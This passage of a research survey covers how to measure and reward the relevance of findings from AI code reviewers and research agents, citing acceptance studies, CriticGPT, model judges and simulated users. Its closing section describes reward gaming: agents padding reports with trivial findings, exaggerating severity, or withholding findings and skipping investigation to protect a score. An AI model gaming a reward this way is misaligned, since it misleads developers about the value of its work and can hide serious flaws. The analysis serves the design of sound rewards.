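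Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, looked at the code instead of the replies. They analysed 4,486 comments by four AI reviewers that run on GitHub's automation service, and 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects. Language models judged whether later changes had addressed each comment. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of the human ones. The paper's discussion describes these as rates for valid comments, meaning those with a specific suggestion, but its data show they cover all comments. For valid comments alone, the rates were about 9% for the four AI tools combined and 79% for human reviewers.

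The tools in that study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are now very old. Human reviewers also have more power over the author than the tools do. At Google, for example, they typically withhold approval until the author addresses their comments. The gap between 9% and 79% therefore reflects the reviewers' authority as well as the usefulness of their comments.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) reports much higher figures, based on 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects. It counts a comment as resolved if someone marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. The agents are newer, but the signal is also weaker, because a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything.

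| Source | What counted as acceptance | Which comments counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later code addressed the comment | English comments on merged changes | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply agreed to act | Only comments with a reply | 36.4% |
| Atlassian | The line changed afterwards | Comments that passed the filter | 40% to 45% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone closed the thread | All comments by three agents | 54.8% to 72.9% |

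These rates show how much the choice of signal can affect what an agent learns. An agent that learns from closed threads will count a comment as a success even if someone dismissed it without reading it. Buyers can't use these rates to determine which product is best.

### Silence

Lin and colleagues started with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments and dropped the 91% that had no reply. The acceptance rate for the full set could be anywhere from 3.4%, if developers rejected every comment they didn't answer, to 94%, if they quietly accepted all of those. The replies can't narrow this range, because people who answer a comment may differ from people who don't.

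When a finding gets no response, people may not have seen it, may have fixed the problem without comment, or may have decided it didn't matter. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, notes that when developers often ignore a rule's warnings, the warnings may be false or may give them nothing they can act on. Those two faults need different remedies. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them (24%).

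An agent should treat silence as missing information unless it knows that the person opened the finding. It can check later versions of the code for a fix. It can also ask about a small random sample of unanswered findings, offering one-click reasons such as "wrong", "already known", "not important", "not now" or "unclear". The answers would show how to interpret the rest.

Treating an issue as unwanted because no human reviewer raised it is just as risky. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo review changes that people had already reviewed. They inspected 292 of its comments that matched nothing a person had written and judged about 40% of them meaningful. The projects' developers did not assess the comments, but some would probably have wanted to know about the meaningful ones.

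### Findings that nobody sees

Once a filter blocks a kind of finding, people stop seeing it, so their reactions can't correct the filter if it was wrong. Under Greptile's rule, three upvotes would unblock a group of comments that had three downvotes, but people can't upvote comments they don't see. Unless old votes expire, three developers who downvoted logging comments in 2024 could prevent their successors from seeing any similar comments.

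The remedy is occasional *exploration*, which means sending a few findings that the filter would have blocked. Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 comments a month, and the agent posts 50 of them, chosen at random. If developers act on five, about 100 of the 1,000 were probably worth posting, though with such a small sample the real number could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 220. At 5 minutes per comment, the team spends about four hours on the experiment. When the agent retrains its model, it should count each of the 50 comments 20 times, because each one represents 20 blocked comments.

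Exploration often misses rare, serious problems. If one of the 1,000 blocked comments described a flaw like the one in curl's HTTP/2 uploads, a random sample of 50 would miss it 95% of the time. So an agent should not let past reactions block any finding about a problem that could do serious harm.

### Easy fixes

People act more readily on findings that are easy to fix. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. Sun and colleagues found a larger difference, with developers addressing 23.2% of the AI comments that were more than half code but only 4.2% of those with no code. Comments with code may also be more specific or more accurate, so ease probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

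A model trained on these reactions will tend to favour small, convenient corrections. Suppose developers fix 90% of the spelling mistakes an agent reports, saving 2 minutes each, and 30% of the timing errors, saving 10 hours each. Spelling mistakes rank first by acceptance, but reporting one saves less than 2 minutes on average, while reporting a timing error saves 180 minutes. An agent should therefore estimate the chance of action and the value of action separately, then multiply them. This also reduces the incentive to raise the acceptance rate by reporting trivia.

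An agent could attach a ready-made fix to a random half of similar findings to learn how much the fix affects whether developers accept them. If developers accept far more of the findings with fixes, the low acceptance of the rest was partly due to the work involved. The agent should then offer more fixes rather than conclude that the team doesn't care about these findings.

Whether people act on a comment also depends on who receives it. Sun and colleagues found that contributors with the fewest previous contributions to a project addressed 16.1% of valid AI comments, while the most experienced addressed 3.3%. Newcomers may need more help, or they may be less able to recognise bad advice. If most reactions come from newcomers, the agent will learn what they accept rather than what the project's leaders want. An agent can reduce this error by comparing reactions within each group and giving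 extra weight to the people who set the project's priorities.

### Changing priorities

A filter can also become outdated. When Atlassian extended its reviewer from a limited number of projects to all of its own, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%. Atlassian had trained the ranker on about 10,000 comments, mostly from the first projects. After it retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from across the company, the share returned to about 40%. Here the reviewer was serving different people, but the same kind of error would occur if a team changed its priorities.

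One remedy is to count recent reactions more heavily. If an agent halves the weight of a reaction every three months, one from six months ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. Discounting older reactions leaves less data to learn from, so a team that rarely changes its standards should use a longer period. curl's maintainers raised their bar for a LOW rating within a year, so an agent working for them would need a short one.

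The agent should also check whether the findings themselves have changed. In 2014, "Not useful" clicks on one of Google's documentation checks rose sharply because of a bug in the check, which its developer traced using click records and users' bug reports. Retraining a filter on those clicks would have taught it to hide documentation warnings, although the check itself needed repair.

### Leaked answers and wrong labels

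Before AI reviewers, researchers spent years training classifiers to pick out *actionable warnings*, the static analysis warnings that developers would act on. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) traced the strong results of a leading set of features, the "Golden Features", to duplicated data and *data leakage*. Leakage means that a model has information during testing that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, a model might predict whether developers will fix a warning using the number of times they changed the file that year, including the change that fixed it. Duplicates can also inflate results, because a model can be tested on warnings it memorised during training.

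Many of the labels were also wrong. Researchers usually called a warning actionable if it appeared in one version of a program but not in a later one. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough*, had three experienced developers check 200 warnings labelled this way, and only 39 (19.5%) pointed to real bugs that the change had fixed. In one case, Infer warned that a program might use a null pointer, although the code already checked for that. The warning disappeared when someone reorganised the code for an unrelated reason.

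Xue and colleagues improved the labels by checking whether the description of the change mentioned the problem and whether the new code looked like a typical fix. Only 287 of the 1,889 supposedly actionable warnings passed these tests, and in a sample of 200 that passed, 79.5% were real bugs. Judging by the two samples, the stricter labels kept roughly 230 of about 370 real bugs, so a model trained on them would learn little about bugs that developers fix without explanation. The labels also don't show whether the team needed the fix.

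An agent's developers can avoid the worst of these errors by using only information available when the agent reported each finding. They should train on older findings and test on newer ones, remove near-copies that appear in both sets, and have people check a sample of the labels.

They should also compare the model with a very simple rule, as *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* recommends. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and the best had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76%. But developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, so a program that always predicted rejection would score 72% on an F1 calculated for rejections alone. A filter built on that program would block every useful comment.

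## Turning relevance into a training reward

Training can change what an agent looks for, whereas a filter only chooses among findings the agent has already produced. To train an agent by reinforcement learning to report relevant findings, developers need a reward that measures relevance. Nobody can observe relevance directly, so they have to use signals that correlate with it.

### Six signals

| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss |
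|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Whether a reader values the finding on reading it | Whether acting on it helps |
| Acceptance | Whether someone acts on it | How much the action was worth |
| Later outcome | What happened after the decision | Effects that take years or have other causes |
| Executable test | Whether the problem exists or a fix works | Whether the principal wants the fix |
| Model judge with a rubric (a list of written criteria) | Whether another model thinks the finding meets the criteria | Priorities that the rubric leaves out |
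| Simulated principal | Whether it suits priorities that a designer invented | How real principals differ from the simulation |

Acceptance data also has the biases described in the previous section, such as a preference for easy fixes.

Developers can combine these signals. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends basing the reward on running the code where possible. One system it describes adds a preference score only after the code has passed its tests, so a pleasing style can't make up for a failure. The same order would suit findings, which would be scored for relevance only after passing a check for correctness. But in vulnerability detection, the survey notes, running the code often gives a weak signal or no reliable one, so researchers have mostly rewarded agreement with existing labels.

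A test can also measure whether a comment is useful to someone who has to act on it. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) presents two rewards for an AI reviewer. One scores how close a comment is in meaning to a human reviewer's. For the other, a second model edits the code using the AI's comment, and the result is compared with the developer's own change. A comment that only calls a function needlessly complex may be correct, but it gives the second model little information about what to change.

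Both rewards are accurate only if the human reviewer's comment records everything the project wanted. If the reviewer overlooked a serious bug, an AI comment about it would receive a low reward. The Code Review Agent Benchmark, discussed earlier, has the same limitation.

### Scoring a whole report

Whatever signals developers choose, they have to combine them into one number for each report. A simple reward is:

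reward = Σ (w × v − c) − m × Σ v

The first sum covers the findings the agent reported, and the second covers the wanted findings it missed.

- **w** is 1 if the finding is correct and the principal wants it, and 0 otherwise.
- **v** and **c** are the finding's value and the cost of checking it, as in the reporting rule given earlier.
- **m** sets the extra penalty for missing a priority.

The extra penalty covers harm caused by silence, beyond the lost value of the finding. For example, a team may take a short report as a sign that its code is safe and release it sooner. If silence causes no such harm, m should be zero, and the reward leads to the same decisions as the reporting rule. With a positive m, the agent should report a finding when p, the chance that it is wanted, satisfies p × (1 + m) × v > c, so a higher m makes the agent report findings that are less likely to be wanted.

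A hypothetical codebase contains 12 real problems. The team wants to know only about problem A, which is worth 20 hours, and problem B, which is worth 6. Each finding takes an hour to check.

| Report | Reward if m = 0 | Reward if m = 0.5 | Reward if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −13 | −26 |
| A only | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| A and B | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| All 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The best report is the same in every column, but an agent that can't yet recognise B may have to choose between sending A alone and sending everything. It should send A alone if m is 0 or 0.5, but everything if m is 1. A developer who sets the penalty too high will therefore train the agent to send the team too many findings.

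The penalty for missed priorities is the hardest part to calculate, because someone has to know what the agent should have found. In 2024, OpenAI addressed this by paying people to hide bugs in code.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers during training. Those ratings are the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict people's judgments and then scores the model in training. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train the critic too:

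1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors rated three of these critiques alongside their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
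5. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the hidden bug, whether it was comprehensive (left out no clear and severe problem), and whether it included nitpicks or *hallucinated* bugs, which don't exist. They also scored its overall helpfulness, with instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. These scores cover most of the reward above, since comprehensiveness corresponds to missed priorities and nitpicks correspond to reading that isn't worth the time.

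When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, without the hidden bugs, the critics did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for, and that this made the reward model less accurate.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with hidden bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT but more than people did. When contractors could edit its critiques, the results were about as comprehensive and contained fewer of these faults.

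Another test came closer to measuring relevance because the critiques could change a decision. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic objected, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of such answers. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to.

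### Trading nitpicks against missed bugs

Longer critiques were more likely to contain both the hidden bug and a nitpick. A critic trained with reinforcement learning alone made claims that were more often right, but it missed more bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, that lets a user choose after training how to balance finding more bugs against making fewer wrong claims.

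The procedure forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It generates four versions and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic extend each of them with a comment on another passage, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That produces 28 critiques, since the first round gives four and each of the other three gives eight. It picks the one with the highest total:

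total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.5 to a critique that quotes two passages and 0.9 to one that quotes five. If each quoted passage adds a length bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. If the bonus is 0.3, the longer one scores higher, 2.4 to 2.1. These numbers are invented, but a user could get longer critiques in the same way, by raising the bonus without retraining the model.

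McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most. The length bonus is also the same for every passage, so it controls only how many problems the critic mentions. The reward model determines which ones, and it was trained on the judgments of contractors reviewing short pieces of code for a stranger. CriticGPT could therefore learn what programmers generally consider serious, but not what a particular team had decided to accept.

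### OpenAI's code reviewer

A critic that helps paid raters can afford to be wordier than one that interrupts developers at work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI later built into Codex, its coding agent. They accepted that it would miss slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer unhelpful comments, because people stop using a noisy tool. Their rule is that the reviewer should look for comments that maximise:

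P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer is 80% sure of a bug that would take an hour to deal with later. Checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 30 minutes' worth of damage. On average, the comment saves 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 32 minutes. Now suppose the reviewer is certain of a typo that would waste one minute later, but the comment takes two minutes to check. Sending it loses a minute, and greater accuracy can't change that because the reviewer is already certain. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

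The rule has terms for both truth and importance, but "cost saved" depends on the user. OpenAI therefore lets developers adjust the balance with instructions that range from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Teams can put these instructions in a file in the repository. The rule has no penalty for missed bugs, and the post doesn't explain how OpenAI used the rule in training, if it did.

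The right balance also depends on who receives the output. When an automated checker scores a model that is learning to write code, Trębacz and colleagues want the checker to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. The checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer intended. A reviewer that reports to people usually lacks that information and has to earn their trust, so the researchers train it separately.

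By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex.

These figures suggest that many comments were worth acting on. But Codex often helped make the changes, and people accept easy fixes more readily. The figures also don't measure how many important problems the reviewer left out, so we can't use them to judge whether OpenAI gave up too much recall.

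### Rewarding an honest forecast

Developers can ask an agent to forecast the chance that people will accept a finding and reward it for accuracy, instead of rewarding it only for sending findings that people accept. The reward has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means the agent gets the highest reward on average by stating its true belief.

A common one is 1 minus the squared error. Let q be the agent's forecast and y the result, which is 1 if the principal accepts the finding and 0 if not:

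reward = 1 − (q − y)²

Suppose the true chance of acceptance is 0.3. If the agent states 0.3, it earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when the principal accepts the finding and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the principal doesn't. The average is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. If the agent states 0.9, it earns 0.99 or 0.19, which averages only 0.43. For any true chance p, the average is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so honesty is always the best policy.

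Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 minus the size of the error and the true probability were 0.3, an agent that stated 0.3 would average 0.58, while one that stated 0 would average 0.70. Training would then push the agent to state 0 for every unlikely finding.

An honest forecast lets the agent's developers keep the prediction separate from the decision to report. Their reporting rule can combine the forecast with the finding's value and the effort needed to check it. If the team becomes busier, the developers can give that effort more weight without retraining the agent.

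However, this rule rewards accurate forecasts rather than useful findings. An agent that knows a principal will reject a trivial finding can forecast 0 and score a perfect 1, while an honest forecast of 0.5 for an important finding scores 0.75. Developers should therefore score forecasts on findings the agent did not choose, and reward its choice of findings separately. A well-calibrated forecast also reproduces the biases in the acceptance data.

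### Models that judge research

Code reviewers get quick reactions from developers, but the value of a research finding may take years to become clear. Many developers would like a model to judge that value in the meantime. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this for AI safety research, using study proposals rather than finished results.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions that might motivate a study. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

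The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, while other researchers would choose it in an estimated 77%. The other models scored between about 41% and 60%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents, so ability at other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score below 45% about one time in six, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model's judgment is worse than guessing.

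The human figure is also uncertain. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 23% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

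The sample is tiny, but these pairs most resemble an agent's task of choosing between findings for one principal with one request. A judge that favours the most literal answer would train an agent to restate the request in its findings, although something the principal hadn't thought to ask about might be more useful.

Random errors would be less of a problem, because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A judge that is right 60% of the time can give as clear a signal as one that is right 77% of the time if it makes about ten times as many comparisons. But more comparisons can't remove a judge's consistent preference for the wrong thing, and training will strengthen it.

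Stricter instructions don't necessarily make a judge better at telling good work from bad. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests models on research proposals, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak ones but only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose, but a developer who used the stricter judge as a reward would penalise about a quarter of sound proposals.

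A quick rating from one expert may be almost as noisy a reward as a weak model's. In Baig and colleagues' data, researchers' first preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that people held with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap in scores raised it further.

For now, developers should not use a model judge as the main reward for research relevance. They could use it for narrower questions that a person can check, such as whether a finding repeats something the principal already knows. To judge relevance as a whole, they would do better to collect fewer comparisons from people and give the people making them time to argue. Even then, the reward would measure what researchers prefer, which may differ from what turns out to be valuable.

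### Judging after the outcome

Later events can test those preferences. In *Proof of Time*, a benchmark of scientific judgment, models see only evidence from before a certain date and predict what happened to research ideas afterwards, including citations, awards and benchmark results. *TastyBench* tested whether models could tell which papers would gain citations fastest. They did badly, but the paper also raises doubts about citations as a measure of good research. Citations also reflect the interests of a whole field, so they may reveal little about whether a finding helped a particular principal.

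A more direct approach is to ask the principal for another rating after the outcome of the decision is known. People's first ratings depend on what they expect to happen, and an AI system can raise their expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by simulating the outcome before asking for a rating.

In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. It can see each product's features, but the customer can't. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. Under their method, the customer chooses a product and learns whether it has the required feature before rating the conversation. Language models simulated the customers during training.

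Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each choice scored 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price of the one they bought.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
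| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. But the chatbot trained on immediate ratings left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

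The same could happen with findings. A maintainer may welcome a report of a critical vulnerability, then spend three hours finding out that no real user is at risk. The maintainer's rating would be a better reward if it were collected after that work rather than before it.

This method has limits. People who bought nothing in the study received no new information, and a team that ignores a finding may also never learn what it was worth. It is also much harder to simulate whether attackers would have found a flaw than whether a product has a feature. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the AI no reason to mislead people, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the AI told them. But the AI could still learn the wrong priorities from those mistakes. If attackers exploited every flaw in the simulation, for example, every security finding would look valuable.

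### Principals with hidden priorities

Developers can also use a language model to simulate the principal. They write a set of priorities and give it to the model, but don't show it to the agent. Because the developers know the priorities, they can calculate every term in the reward, including the penalty for missed findings.

*PB-GRPO* (2026) uses this design for conversation. Its 128 simulated people have 32 types of hidden preference, such as wanting practical advice or wanting someone to listen patiently. Four people share each preference but differ in their situation and way of speaking, so an agent can't do well just by associating a preference with one style of writing. The reward also depends on a model judge, which scores how well the conversation satisfied the hidden preference.

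Simulated people are often too helpful. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), some researchers have responded by automatically rewriting precise requests as vague ones. They reward the agent for finishing the task and for suiting the user's preferences, and the agent learns to ask questions only when it needs to.

But vaguer users don't always produce better agents. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on customer service and booking tasks, and randomly hid some of the simulated user's sentences from the agent. With 40% of sentences hidden, the success rate of a model trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on the customer service tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on the booking tasks.

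Training on incomplete replies did not fix this. On booking tasks with 40% of sentences hidden, a model trained under those conditions succeeded 74.8% of the time, about as often as one trained on complete replies. Prompting agents to allow for missing information made them ask five times as often after losing part of a reply, but their success rates changed by less than two percentage points.

Bao and colleagues think part of the problem is how the training assigned credit. The standard method gives every step in a conversation the same credit, whether it is a useful question or a repeated failed search. They instead have the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. Training then compares steps from different attempts that had reached the same situation. This raised success on the booking tasks from 74.8% to 81.5%, but three runs of a single setup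 differed by up to 6.1 points, so the true improvement may be smaller. On the customer service tasks, the gain was 3.5 points.

An agent that gets only one score for a long list of findings has a similar problem. Developers could compare reports that differ by a single finding to see how much that finding added. But the users in this experiment had stated what they wanted before the sentences were lost, and the problem is harder when a principal has never put a priority into words.

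The choice of simulator matters too. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that ordinary language models playing users can substantially distort how difficult an interaction is. It instead trains a simulator on human conversations and teaches it 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models that neither group had trained with. The result shows that the agents could adapt to new simulated users, but real people may behave differently.

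None of these projects trains an agent to choose findings, but their methods could be adapted. A developer could take one codebase with known flaws and invent several principals for it, each with a different threat model, release date and amount of time for reading. Reporting the same finding would earn a reward with one principal and a penalty with another, so the agent could do well only by working out whom it was reporting to. The developer could also draw the priorities from real teams' past decisions instead of inventing them, and keep some teams out of training to test whether the agent had learned to recognise priorities it hadn't been trained on.

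## How agents can game a relevance reward, and what limits it

Training makes an agent repeat whatever raised its reward, even if it helps nobody. *Reward gaming*, which researchers often call reward hacking, means scoring well on the measured reward while failing at what it was meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. If it happens to describe a minor bug in alarming terms and gets a higher reward, training will make alarming descriptions more common.

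### Easy acceptances

Suppose developers reward an agent for each finding the principal accepts. The agent can report either ten trivial findings, such as spelling mistakes in comments, or one serious flaw. In this invented example, the principal accepts 90% of trivial findings but has only a 40% chance of accepting the serious one, perhaps because it is hard to fix. Each trivial fix is worth 0.1 hours, and its report takes 0.2 hours to read. The serious fix is worth 20 hours, and its report takes 3 hours to read.

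| Report | Average acceptances | Hours gained from fixes | Hours spent reading | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trivial findings | 9 | 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |
| One serious finding | 0.4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| All eleven | 9.4 | 8.9 | 5 | 3.9 |

The trivial findings earn more than twenty times as much reward as the serious one but leave the principal worse off, so an agent with limited time to search would learn to look for spelling mistakes.

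Joar Skalse and colleagues formally described such failures in 2022. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their definition of reward hacking as increasing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that decreases the true objective. A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for what people want, as acceptances do here. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of behaviours, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy and lower the true objective, unless the two rank all behaviours identically or one of them gives every behaviour the same score.

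An imperfect proxy can be safe when the agent has fewer options. If the agent in the example could only send the serious finding or stay silent, it couldn't game the acceptance count, because sending the finding is better on both measures.

A reward that also counts value and reading time, like the one in the previous section, would match the last column of the table. But someone has to decide that the serious fix is worth 20 hours. If the principal sets the value of every finding, that also takes time. If the agent's own severity label determines the value, the agent can get a higher reward by exaggerating the severity.

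### Exaggerated severity

curl's bug bounty, which paid people for confirmed vulnerabilities, created the same incentive. Stenberg's posts on daniel.haxx.se, including *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, put the payments at roughly $500 for a LOW vulnerability, $2,500 for a MEDIUM and almost $5,000 for a HIGH. Suppose a reporter knows that a flaw is LOW but argues for MEDIUM, with a 10% chance of convincing the team. The average payment rises from $500 to $700. Unless exaggeration costs the reporter something, any chance of success makes it worthwhile.

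Stenberg says it is normal for a researcher to rate a problem several degrees worse than the curl team does. When the project began handling minor vulnerabilities in public, he wrote in a post published alongside *curl on OSS-Scanner* that reports understating a problem's severity were "basically unheard of". These are one maintainer's impressions, not counts, though the project has handled well over a thousand reports.

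curl's defence is that its maintainers set the severity themselves, sometimes against the reporter's wishes. This is expensive. In 2025, each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total.

A model could assess severity more cheaply, but the models that Feng and colleagues tested had the same upward bias as the reporters. Training small models on past ratings helped only a little. The best reached 56% accuracy, and that figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test reports to choose its training settings. Simple word-counting programs made a different mistake, rating most reports Medium. The upward bias therefore seems to come from how language models read a report, so an agent could learn to write reports that exploit it.

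The assessor should also not see the first agent's verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models review the same code with different accompanying information. Telling a model that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable changed its verdicts, with an average effect of 23.5% on a measure based on shifts in correct detections and false alarms. Changing how the prompt framed the task had a larger effect of 33.2%. Alarming information made models flag more code, but precision hardly changed, which suggests they had not become better at finding flaws.

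Showing the assessor only the attack's conditions and demonstrated effects would help limit gaming, but it would also hide the agent's reasoning. The assessor sometimes needs that reasoning, because a serious flaw can look like an ordinary crash until someone explains how to exploit it.

An agent penalised for exaggerating could learn to understate. Stenberg considers curl's public handling of minor flaws reasonably safe because reporters almost never rate a serious flaw too low. Such an agent might, and so post a HIGH vulnerability where attackers can read it. The penalty should therefore cover errors in both directions and be larger for labelling a serious flaw as minor than for the reverse.

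### What curl's bounty shows about payment

Curl's bug bounty ran from April 2019 to the end of January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, largely because of invented reports written with AI. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make problems up. The penalty for an invalid report was also weak. HackerOne, the website through which curl received reports, lowered the sender's reputation, but a new user could open another account.

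By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), invented reports had stopped being a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. Ending payments for reports may have helped, but curl was still receiving them at about double the 2025 rate. In *The pressure*, written before the middle of the year, Stenberg puts the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

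These events don't isolate the effect of payment, because other things changed at the same time. When curl ended the bounty, it also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March. AI tools were also improving, and almost every reporter was using them. Before that, the bounty had attracted good reports for years.

Comparisons with other projects don't settle the question either. HackerOne's figures show that reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, held steady or fell slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation but left open why curl suffered more than the others.

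People can also want public credit for a vulnerability, and ending the bounty didn't remove that motive. Anthropic's scanner labelled 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities in November, when there was no bounty. Payment probably did contribute to the flood of reports in 2025, but mainly because AI let people write a plausible report with almost no effort and newcomers faced no penalty for a bad one.

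### Staying silent

If developers penalise unwanted findings to stop a flood of them, an agent can protect its score by reporting less. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) measured a similar effect in a model trained to judge whether programs correctly solve programming problems. In one of two otherwise matched training runs, the researchers penalised the model for accepting an incorrect program.

| Hard problems | No penalty | Penalty |
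|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs that were correct (precision) | 77.78% | 80.98% |
| Correct programs that the model accepted (recall) | 76.67% | 62.86% |

These rates imply that, for every 100 correct programs, the penalty prevented about seven wrong acceptances and caused about 14 correct programs to be missed. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance did at least twice as much harm as a missed correct program. An agent that withholds findings faces a similar trade-off, although a missed vulnerability could do far more harm than an unnecessary report.

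In another run, the model earned reward only for matching the reference verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were unacceptable, it could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it used its testing tools less. An agent working for someone who rejects most findings could learn the same shortcut and stop investigating.

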